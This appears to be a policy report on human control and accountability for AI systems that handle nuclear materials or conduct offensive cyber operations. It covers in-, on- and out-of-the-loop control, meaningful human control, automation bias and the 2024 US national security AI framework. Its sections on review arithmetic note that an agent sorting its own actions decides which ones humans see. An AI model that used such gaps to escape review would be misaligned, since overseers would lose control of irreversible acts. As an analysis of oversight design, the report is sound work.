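# Human control and accountability for AI in nuclear materials handling and offensive cyber operations

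## Accountability, human control and the two kinds of work

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) broadly means that a person can direct what an AI system does and stop it when it goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an act to someone who can impose consequences. Both matter most in work where one mistake can kill people or start a conflict. Such work includes handling nuclear materials and conducting offensive cyber operations, which enter, disrupt or damage another party's computer systems without its consent.

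If an AI system sends a container of plutonium to the wrong place in a store, or malware directed by an AI system disables a hospital, the person who answers for the result may not be the person who could have prevented it. A minister may be accountable for an operation that she had no practical means of stopping once it began, while the engineer who could have stopped it does not have to explain the outcome to anyone.

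### Handling nuclear materials

People who handle nuclear materials process uranium and plutonium from one form into another, store, move and measure them, and keep accounts of how much there is and where. Much of the processing takes place in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls, because plutonium dust, once inhaled, irradiates a worker from inside the body. If material leaks out of a glove box, the plant has had a release.

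A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction, caused by too much fissile material (the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain such a reaction) in the wrong arrangement. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* counts 22 of them in processing work, all of which began with an unintended build-up of material. Twenty-one involved solutions or mixtures with water or organic chemicals, and one involved plutonium metal. Liquid greatly reduces the amount of material that a chain reaction needs, and liquids are harder to handle and control than solids. The danger is the burst of radiation, which can kill people standing nearby. The energy released is modest, since the largest accidents produced about 10^19 fissions, roughly the energy in ten litres of petrol. The standard case histories are in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review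 of Criticality Accidents* (2000), which American and Russian specialists compiled.

Theft is the third danger, and the thief may be an employee with every right to be in the room. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, treats this insider as a problem in its own right. Guards and fences do little against such a person, so plants also rely on bookkeeping. The central figure is "material unaccounted for", which the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* defines as

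MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 20 and ships 15 should hold 105. If its staff then measure 104.8, MUF is 0.2 kg. For sealed items, which staff simply count, the figure should be zero, and anything else signals a problem to investigate. Powders and solutions are less tidy, since every measurement carries some error, and somebody has to judge whether 0.2 kg is error or loss.

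The accounts can also balance when material is missing. If a plant calculates the contents of its waste by subtracting what left a process step from what entered it, MUF comes to zero whatever has happened to the material. An AI system that filled in missing measurements from the rest of the ledger would have the same effect. This is a safety risk as well as a security risk, because a tank that the ledger lists as empty may still hold solution when the next batch arrives.

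In its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, describes accounts at three levels: a single area within a plant, the plant, and the state. Its guide *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* explains how to use the same records against theft. IAEA safeguards, however, are not designed to establish who was responsible for a diversion, which is a job for the plant and its government.

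### Carrying out an offensive cyber operation

The British government defines offensive cyber operations as adding, deleting or manipulating data on a system or network to produce a physical, virtual or "cognitive" effect. A cognitive effect influences what an adversary believes or decides. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition. Britain is also one of the few countries to have published an outline of how such an operation proceeds. The National Cyber Force, which draws its staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, gave the outline in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023).

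Planners first define the objective, the signs of success, the resources and the risks. They then develop the operation by gathering intelligence, preparing the technical means, writing a plan and assessing what might go wrong. Proposals pass through several approval stages along the way. In the delivery stage, officials complete the authorisations and the force deploys its tools. Afterwards, the force measures the effect, reviews the operation and reports. Planning often takes a long time, but the decision to proceed may have to come in real time.

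An edition of American doctrine quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* also required national-level approval and "careful consideration of projected effects". The Defense Department has since revised the text, as DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* reports. The doctrine has confined US military cyber attacks to military targets, according to Federal News Network. If a force follows that rule, harm to a hospital would come from error or from an attack spreading beyond its target.

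Malware that copies itself can spread beyond its target because a defence ministry and a hospital may run the same commercial software. A hospital may also depend on a network or supplier that the attackers took to be purely military. Infosecurity Magazine's *Responsible Cyber Operations* names SolarWinds, WannaCry and NotPetya as incidents with widespread impacts, and WannaCry disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The Record reports that Britain calls NotPetya "reckless" and contrasts it with its own "accountable", "precise" and "calibrated" operations. That is the National Cyber Force's description of itself, and outsiders can hardly check it. The force concedes that measuring effects is often very hard, because it is fairly easy to see that a device has stopped working but much harder to see what difference this made to the adversary.

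### What AI can do in each

An AI system can advise people, it can control equipment or software directly, or it can work as an AI agent, a model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps without instruction at each one. (Readers of recent US documents will meet another name for the technology. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page explains that both terms refer to the same systems.)

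In recent nuclear examples, AI is mostly used to give advice. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes an AI assistant for commercial nuclear plants. BIC Magazine's *NVIDIA and Oklo tap Los Alamos expertise to power nuclear-enabled AI factories* covers an agreement between a reactor company, a chipmaker and Los Alamos to develop AI models for research on fuel that contains plutonium.

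An AI system that only gives advice can still cause harm. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US, describes an AI system that studies the maintenance records of a reactor's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then cut out unnecessarily more often. Each cut-out can shut down the reactor, and the repeated shutdowns strain the safety systems. The software did not act directly on any safety system, and its users might have classed it as an office efficiency tool.

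An AI system's errors can do more harm when it controls equipment directly, but the benefits may still outweigh the risks. The three regulators suggest that in a glove box, the risk of an AI system damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to workers. They are warier of AI in reactor control and protection, where people may have no time to check an output before it takes effect. A nuclear AI agent would go further and might plan a week's container movements, order them and update the ledger itself.

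In a cyber operation, an adviser might summarise intelligence or estimate which civilian services depend on a target. A controlling system might decide when malware acts and on which machines. An agent might carry out a general instruction through the whole delivery stage, making choices that no planner foresaw.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms are usually used to describe human control over a system's actions. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody watches, or when nobody could step in before the action takes effect.

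When a robotic arm moves containers of plutonium around a store, the operator is in the loop if the arm stays locked until she approves each move the software proposes. She is on the loop if the arm works through a list of moves while she follows on a screen and can press a stop button. She is out of the loop if the arm works overnight and she reads the log in the morning. When software deletes a terrorist group's files, an officer is in the loop if he approves each deletion, and on the loop if he watches the deletions and can halt them. He is out of the loop once the software runs on a network he can no longer reach.

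These terms apply to particular actions, so all of them may apply within one system. A commander who approves the release of self-spreading malware is in the loop for the release but may be out of the loop for everything the malware does next. An investigator therefore learns little from the statement that "a human was in the loop" until she knows which action the human approved.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027, has a similar scale for civil nuclear work. Above level 0, where there is no AI, it runs as follows:

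| NRC level | Who decides | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1, insight | A person, with help from a machine, on matters that do not affect plant safety, security or control | In the loop |
| 2, collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out recommendations that could affect safety, security or control | In the loop |
| 3, operation | A machine, under human supervision | On the loop |
| 4, fully autonomous | A machine, with no reliance on human intervention | Out of the loop |

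Nuclear plants have long used machines that act without human approval. A reactor protection system, for example, starts automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit. The NRC calls this automation because the machine follows a rule that people wrote beforehand. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The difference matters for accountability because an engineer chose the protection system's limit and can be asked to defend it, whereas a trained system may contain no such limit.

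Cyber work faces pressure to move people further from each decision. In the collection that MacColl and colleagues edited, a serving National Cyber Force official who signs as DW argues, in a personal capacity, that operators should receive boundaries for what is proportionate and then use autonomous tools within them. The tools could switch from a planned target to a fleeting one. DW favours this approach because defenders may close off a planned attack within hours, and a new cycle of planning costs time and money. A person would still authorise the operation, but she would be authorising a class of targets, some of them unknown to her. This is hard to reconcile with the force's stated commitment to predictable and controllable tools, unless the boundaries are tight enough to provide the control that individual approval did.

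### Responsibility, accountability and liability

This report distinguishes responsibility, accountability and liability, which are almost interchangeable in everyday speech. A person or body is responsible for an act or its outcome when it is rightly attributed to them. Accountability, as above, is the duty to explain and justify. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, which may or may not require fault.

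Suppose a company stores plutonium and uses an AI system to track the containers. The system alerts staff whenever its records do not match a sensor's reading. A shift engineer, tired of false alarms, switches the alerts off and tells nobody. Weeks later, the system lists a damaged container as sound, and plutonium leaks and contaminates a neighbouring farm. The engineer is responsible because his choice led to the failure. The plant's director did not know what he had done, but she is accountable, meaning that she must explain the failure to a regulator that can close the plant. The company is liable to the farmer, who need not prove that anyone was careless where the law imposes liability without fault, as nuclear law commonly does on operators.

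Now suppose the alerts stay on and the system makes the same mistake, although everyone did their job properly. The director still has to explain and the company still has to pay, but it is no longer obvious who is responsible. Philosophers call this alleged absence of a responsible person a responsibility gap. The three regulators acknowledge that once a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, and that this could affect even the licensing of reactor operators.

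### Why policy groups the two, and where they differ

The United States put both kinds of work on one list of "high-impact" AI uses in October 2024. The grouping is sound because failures in either can be severe and are hard to reverse. According to the American Nuclear Society, criticality accidents since the mid-1970s have tended to close plants for a very long time, and some plants never resumed production. Malware that has copied itself onto thousands of machines is equally hard to recall. Secrecy in both kinds of work also keeps most outsiders from checking what happened.

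The two kinds of work have little in common in pace or setting. Nuclear work is slow and takes place in purpose-built facilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons plants, has set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building of one plutonium processing facility, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Civil operators need a licence, and regulators expect their workers to be trained, certified and continually monitored. After an accident, investigators can usually find the room, the records and the people on shift.

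More people may come to handle the most sensitive nuclear material. Nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) carries a statement in which campaign groups accuse the US government of planning to give private companies 19.7 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium without the public review they say the law requires. This account comes from the plan's opponents. If they are right about the transfer, more organisations would be accountable for the plutonium, but it would still be kept at physical sites that an inspector can visit.

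A cyber operation runs on other people's machines. The attackers did not build them, may misunderstand how they connect to one another, and can lose access at any moment. The operation is also covert. The National Cyber Force does not generally acknowledge its operations, and sometimes intends that the adversary never realise one took place. It therefore answers out of public view to the Foreign and Defence Secretaries, who share accountability, and to a commissioner, a parliamentary committee and a specialist tribunal. MacColl and colleagues note that researchers who study the force have almost no primary evidence about what it has done. The staff of a hospital that such an operation damaged by accident would be in a worse position, because they would have to discover that there had been an attack, and who carried it out, before they could ask anyone to explain it.

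## What makes human control meaningful

Meaningful human control is the usual name for control by a person who has the information, time, understanding and power to change what a system does, and whom others can hold to account for it. This is a stronger requirement than the loop terms, which do not show whether a person was in any position to refuse. For example, an officer who approves each deletion in a cyber operation is in the loop even if he sees only a list of file names that mean nothing to him. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons, and governments still disagree about what it requires.

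### The phrase and its history

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, was responding to its own government. In March 2013 a minister, Lord Astor, had assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and waits for a person to authorise the attack, then called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system applied the laws of war correctly.

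Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some of the parameters of a mission, so a bare promise of human control excludes very little. It asked instead for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least these requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
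- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

An attack may include several targets, but on this account control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need timely thought about the target and the likely effects. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

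The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but they contain no formula for deciding what is excessive. The group Article 36 therefore argued that a human must make that moral judgment, and that better software testing cannot replace it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" reached the United Nations in May 2014, at talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the definition. They could have meant control over weapon systems, over the critical functions of those systems,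 or over attacks. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) tied the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets. The difference matters in practice because a defence ministry can test a weapon thoroughly and keep the power to switch it off while nobody considers any particular attack.

States agreed on a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the consensus ends there. Britain adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed as a line in principle but criticised for its lack of detail. The CCW's expert group used a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and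 control", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* records delegates arguing over its meaning in September 2025. A few participants were still asking for stronger language the following year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate explained how his government could join that consensus. He said that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing law, and that neither term requires constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

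Campaigners wanted the CCW's review conference in November 2026 to open treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, without committing to make it binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. A binding treaty remains possible, since the experts may recommend one, and the Red Cross pointed to 163 states' call for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

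Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to govern nuclear materials handling or offensive cyber operations. The expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), concerns lethal weapon systems that identify, select and engage a target. A robotic arm in a plutonium store is not a weapon, and malware that deletes files fits the description badly. A usable definition of "meaningful human control" has to come instead from the scholars who have tried to define it.

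### Judgment or control

Since 2012, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, list the measures that the directive attached to the phrase. They include safety features in hardware and software, realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, an interface that trained operators can follow, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits on operation, and protection against tampering.

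The case for "judgment" is that soldiers have rarely had strict control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide, using only data from sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile after launch. Yet few people would say that nobody was in charge. The word "appropriate" also allows the standard to differ between an air battle and a raid on a building.

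Horowitz and Scharre gave some support to this argument by examining a stricter definition. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can recall a stone once it has left the sling. Almost every weapon in history would fail this definition, so it cannot identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

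People who prefer "control" answer that judgment is too passive. A person can exercise excellent judgment about a system and later be unable to influence it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes Vignard, who found "control" more precise than "judgment" or talk of loops. She added that "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of the control, and that the phrase "meaningful human control" implies human responsibility for each attack.

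The two phrases are closer in meaning than the diplomacy suggests. Several measures on the American list, such as the off switch and the time limits, are controls in the ordinary sense. The disagreement is about when a human must decide and how much one decision may cover, which neither phrase specifies.

### What an operator needs

To define meaningful human control, Horowitz and Scharre used an example that deliberately lacks it. A person sits in a room with a light bulb and a button. Whenever the bulb lights up, he presses the button, which fires a weapon. He fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets or the consequences. The pilot in the earlier example also acts on a signal from a machine, but she combines it with what she knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and could decide not to fire.

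One definition of meaningful human control was meant to address three worries about autonomous weapons: that nobody would be accountable for a malfunction, that machines would make decisions for which people ought to be morally responsible, and that a faulty weapon might attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it. It was written with an accident in mind from early in the Iraq War of 2003, when the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

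After going through weapons in current use, they concluded that control is meaningful when:

1. operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
2. operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful;
3. designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have had the training to control it.

No single person needs to understand the whole operation. One officer may choose a target and another release the bomb, and each answers for her own part. This makes the account practical for large organisations, but it doesn't settle which level of decision must meet the standard. A senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander orders the raid, and a soldier fires in a fraction of a second. Horowitz and Scharre regarded all of these decisions as significant and left the question open.

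Their method also has a drawback. Because they built the definition to fit weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, those weapons meet it almost automatically, and the definition cannot show that an accepted practice was wrong all along. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), told the UN talks that its account described how people control existing weapons, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

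### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, started from theories of free will. They drew mainly on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone acting under a phobia fails the first requirement, because a good reason to leave the house does not move him. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. However, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because he chose that method.

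Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and turned Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** requires a system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery lie between the person and the effect. It must also respond to the facts on which those reasons depend. The philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge supplied the test. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target:

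- if P were true, the system would register that children are present;
- if P were false, it would not.

Meaningful human control has to hold in situations that did not occur as well as in the one that did. If the commander's relevant reasons changed, the system's behaviour would have to change with them.

A system can pass ordinary tests and still fail this one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. An AI system ordered to disrupt a militia's computers could fail in the same way if it recognised them by an accounting program that every known militia machine runs. It would perform perfectly on those machines, but it would also disrupt a hospital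 that ran the same program, because it was tracking the program.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or otherwise judge her for those effects.

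A person can be responsible for harm without being present when it happens, because responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he started drinking knowing that he would drive.

The same person must understand both what the system can do and that they are responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers who built a container-tracking system for a plutonium store know that it was never trained to recognise a damaged container, but assume that the store's managers will deal with damage. The managers know that they answer for the store, but believe that the system detects damage. Everyone is competent and well-intentioned, but no one knows both that the system misses damage and that they are responsible for dealing with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers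 and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. They propose both training and institutional design to ensure that somebody able to prevent the harm also expects to answer for it.

A person can have meaningful control and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, because she wants the military advantage, keeps control in this sense and is clearly to blame. The account also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. For example, a cyber tool may follow the operator's wishes exactly while ignoring limits that a minister set. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, has since tried to remove an ambiguity in the debate and make the idea easier for designers to use.

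Tracking is harder to verify than to state because nobody can test a system in every situation it might meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that engineers must settle on a reasonable threshold of reliability. They also suggest making verification easier by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under control on a road that cyclists cannot enter. Operators of a plutonium store can simplify its layout with fixed rails and locked doors, but attackers cannot so easily rearrange somebody else's network.

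### Four questions about any act

Together, these accounts suggest four questions, which ask whether a particular person had the information, the time, the understanding, and the power to stop or change a particular act. The questions about information and understanding come from Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre, and the tracing condition. The question about time keeps the sensible part of the robot arms committee's demand for deliberation. The question about power does the same for the committee's demand for a way to abort, without requiring that every weapon be recallable.

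| Question | How control fails in a plutonium store | How control fails in a cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: did she know what the system was about to do, and why? | The screen gives the number of a move but not the contents of the container | The officer sees a list of machines but not who depends on them |
| Time: could she think before the act took effect? | Forty proposed moves arrive in one minute | The tool has finished before the alert appears |
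| Understanding: did she know what the system does badly? | Nobody told her that it cannot recognise damage | The officer wrongly believes that it can recognise a hospital |
| Power: could she stop or change the act? | The stop button halts the display while the arm keeps moving | The force has lost its connection to the tool |

A "no" to any of the four questions makes control doubtful, because the others do not compensate for it. Having three hours to review a recommendation does not help someone who cannot see the evidence behind it. The answers can also change during an operation. The pilot may be able to answer "yes" to all four before she fires, but if nobody can redirect the missile, she loses her power over it at launch. The test therefore applies at the last moment when she could have acted differently.

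Accountability needs a separate check, because it does not always fall on the person who had control.

### How well people check machines

The questions concern what a person could have done, but people often do less than they could. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should have been checked or rejected. The opposite error, distrusting good advice because it came from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

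*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a later paper by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with help from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrusting it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' overconfidence, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

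The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences, so the effect may differ in size for a trained officer or a plant operator. But the shape of the curve still suggests that a short course could leave operators at the worst point on the curve if it makes them comfortable with a system without teaching them where it fails.

Supervising an AI agent differs from weighing one recommendation because the supervisor must decide repeatedly whether to let the agent act. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how people supervise its programming agent. New users approved all the agent's actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from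 being in the loop to being on the loop. That may be a sensible use of attention, but these are a developer's figures about its own product, and a count of interruptions does not measure how many mistakes users missed.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite earlier researchers who argue that people who rely on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the results. If so, a checker could keep all her formal powers yet gradually stop meeting the half of the tracing condition that concerns her own role.

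### The arithmetic of review

Even an unbiased reviewer has limited time. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions an hour and a proper review of each takes 30 seconds. One reviewer can check 120 actions an hour, or 12% of them. Reviewing them all would take more than eight hours of work for each hour the agent runs, which would require nine reviewers working without breaks. With only one reviewer, the agent must either wait for her or carry out 880 actions an hour that nobody has examined.

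Suppose that only 2% of the actions cannot be undone, such as mixing two solutions or wiping a disk that has no copy. If only those need approval, the reviewer receives 20 an hour and can spend three minutes on each, six times as long as before. The agent carries out the other 980 without approval. Coverage improves even more, because the reviewer now sees all 20 of the actions that cannot be undone. If she had picked her 120 actions at random from the full thousand, she would have seen between two and three of them on average.

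All of this depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the sorting software recognises 95% of the irreversible actions, one an hour gets through without approval, or eight in a working day. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless actions, the reviewer gets 49 extra requests an hour, 68 in total, and her time for each falls from three minutes to about 53 seconds. Tuning the software to miss fewer irreversible actions will usually make it flag more harmless ones.

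It can also be hard to classify an action as reversible or irreversible. A wrong entry in a plutonium ledger is easy to correct until somebody acts on it. A hundred small changes to a network may each be reversible while their combined effect is not. If the agent classifies its own actions, it decides which ones a human sees, so the reviewer's control is limited by the agent's judgment. A list of irreversible actions that people write beforehand is cruder but easier to defend. Nuclear plants add independent checks so that no single list or person has to be right every time.

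The three minutes are also an average. If twenty requests arrive within five minutes, the reviewer must hurry or make the agent wait.

### When there is no time to ask

Some cyber defence decisions must be made faster than a person can approve them. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes an electricity network under attack, where a defence system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading. Approval procedures take minutes or longer, a difference the paper calls a "governance latency gap". If an operator must approve each response, the power may go out before she has read the request. An attacker who lets software make decisions would also beat a defender who waits for human approval.

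People cannot approve each action at that speed, but other forms of control remain possible. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that people exercise authority beforehand by fixing what the system may do, setting thresholds at which it must bring in a human, and making it keep records from which an auditor can reconstruct its actions. Operators of electricity networks already do something similar. They let automated defences block traffic or isolate part of a network, but typically require human authorisation before the defences alter the logic of protective equipment or operate physical switches.

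For decades, armed forces have used weapons that people control without approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. People decide the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off. Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, acknowledged the argument that such weapons can be lawful when the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the weapons run.

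Legal scholars disagree about what counts as meaningful human control. Peter Asaro, among others, holds that a human must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda argues that careful targeting procedures can supply enough control before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since a person can control an outcome from a distance, but they doubt that today's commanders understand the systems well enough. They cite a war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider, including whether her staff could deactivate the weapon at once and whether an enemy could take it over. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes a shorter test based on time, geography and discernment.

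Advance limits on an offensive cyber operation would have to cover target, time and effect. An officer might authorise a tool to act only on certain machines, to stop at midnight, and to delete specified records without affecting anything that controls physical equipment. She can consider each limit for as long as the planning allows. The speed objection is weaker here than in defence, because the attacker usually chooses when to begin. It is somewhat stronger for the fleeting targets against which DW, the National Cyber Force official, favoured autonomous tools.

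Limits on effect are the least reliable of the three. A warship's crew can watch the sky and switch off a gun that is about to hit an airliner, but cyber operators can't watch a network's surroundings in the same way. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that even isolating a system for defence can disrupt connected systems in another country. An order that specifies "no effect on hospitals" works only if the tool can detect that a hospital depends on the machine it is about to disable. When people exercise control in advance, the four questions therefore apply to whoever set the limits. That person probably had enough time, so the harder question is whether they knew enough about the network to set limits that would hold.

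## The 2024 United States framework for AI in national security

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* put nuclear materials and malicious software on the same list of high-impact AI uses. It was in force from 24 October 2024 until June 2026 and carried out part of a broader order by President Biden, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The memorandum named "lack of accountability" among the risks of AI, a heading that covered poor training, automation bias and weak procedures for dealing with misuse. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

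The framework applied to AI that was part of a national security system, meaning a US government information system for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. Civilian guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covered other federal uses of AI. The framework covered new systems and those already in use, including systems that contractors ran for the government. It exempted basic research, applied research that was not meant to produce a particular tool for the agency, and controlled testing.

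### Banned uses, high-impact uses and the rest

The framework sorted uses of AI into three tiers. Agencies could not pursue uses in the top tier, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, making the final decision on someone's immigration status, or removing human involvement from the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. Handling nuclear materials and carrying out cyber operations were not on the banned list.

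Some of the bans were conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before "kinetic action" (physical force) if they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimates. This rule apparently did not cover an AI estimate of how many hospitals would lose the use of their computers in a cyber operation, since the operation might involve no physical force.

The middle tier contained high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. An AI use belonged there if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to safety, national security, international norms or various rights. The framework also presumed AI to be high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of certain listed activities. An AI system whose recommendations people usually follow would meet that test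 even if a person made every decision. Department heads had to add to the list as needed. The framework included no procedure for rebutting the presumption.

Everything else was in the bottom tier, where the framework only encouraged agencies to apply the same safeguards when practicable, so a tool's classification largely determined whether anyone had to check it. AI that affected the jobs of federal staff had a separate category, with extra protections that included notice and, where practicable, a way to appeal.

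### What the two entries covered

The nuclear entry covered "designing, developing, testing, managing, or decommissioning" sensitive nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological materials, devices or systems that could be "at risk of being unintentionally weaponizable". "Managing" is broad enough to include storing, moving and accounting for plutonium.

The phrase about weapons is harder to apply. It clearly fits a process that was meant to treat waste but leaves material pure enough for a bomb. It fits weapons-grade plutonium poorly, because that material is meant to be usable in a weapon. An agency could interpret the phrase to include plutonium that a thief might obtain through someone's mistake, which would cover most plutonium stores. A narrower reading could cover a waste tank but not a vault of weapons-grade metal. Under either reading, the entry is about weapons, so it has little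 bearing on an AI system whose mistakes could cause a criticality accident or a leak from a glove box.

A use of AI could also count as high-impact under a second test, which was better suited to those dangers. For activities inside the United States or affecting US persons, the framework used a list from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the civilian guidance of March 2024. That list includes controlling the safety-critical functions of "nuclear reactors, materials, and waste" and controlling the movements of robots in a workplace.

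The cyber entry covered operating or deploying malicious software designed to let AI "automatically and without human oversight" write or rewrite code in a way that risks unintended behaviour, spread autonomously, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the definition included the absence of oversight, an agency could assign an officer to watch a screen, declare that the tool had human oversight, and conclude that the entry did not apply. The agency would then have no duty under the entry to carry out the tests and training that might have shown the officer's oversight to be ineffective.

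The civilian rules did not have this weakness. The March 2024 guidance included the risks of AI whether or not a human oversaw the decision, and a 2025 OMB memorandum likewise allows AI to be deemed high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

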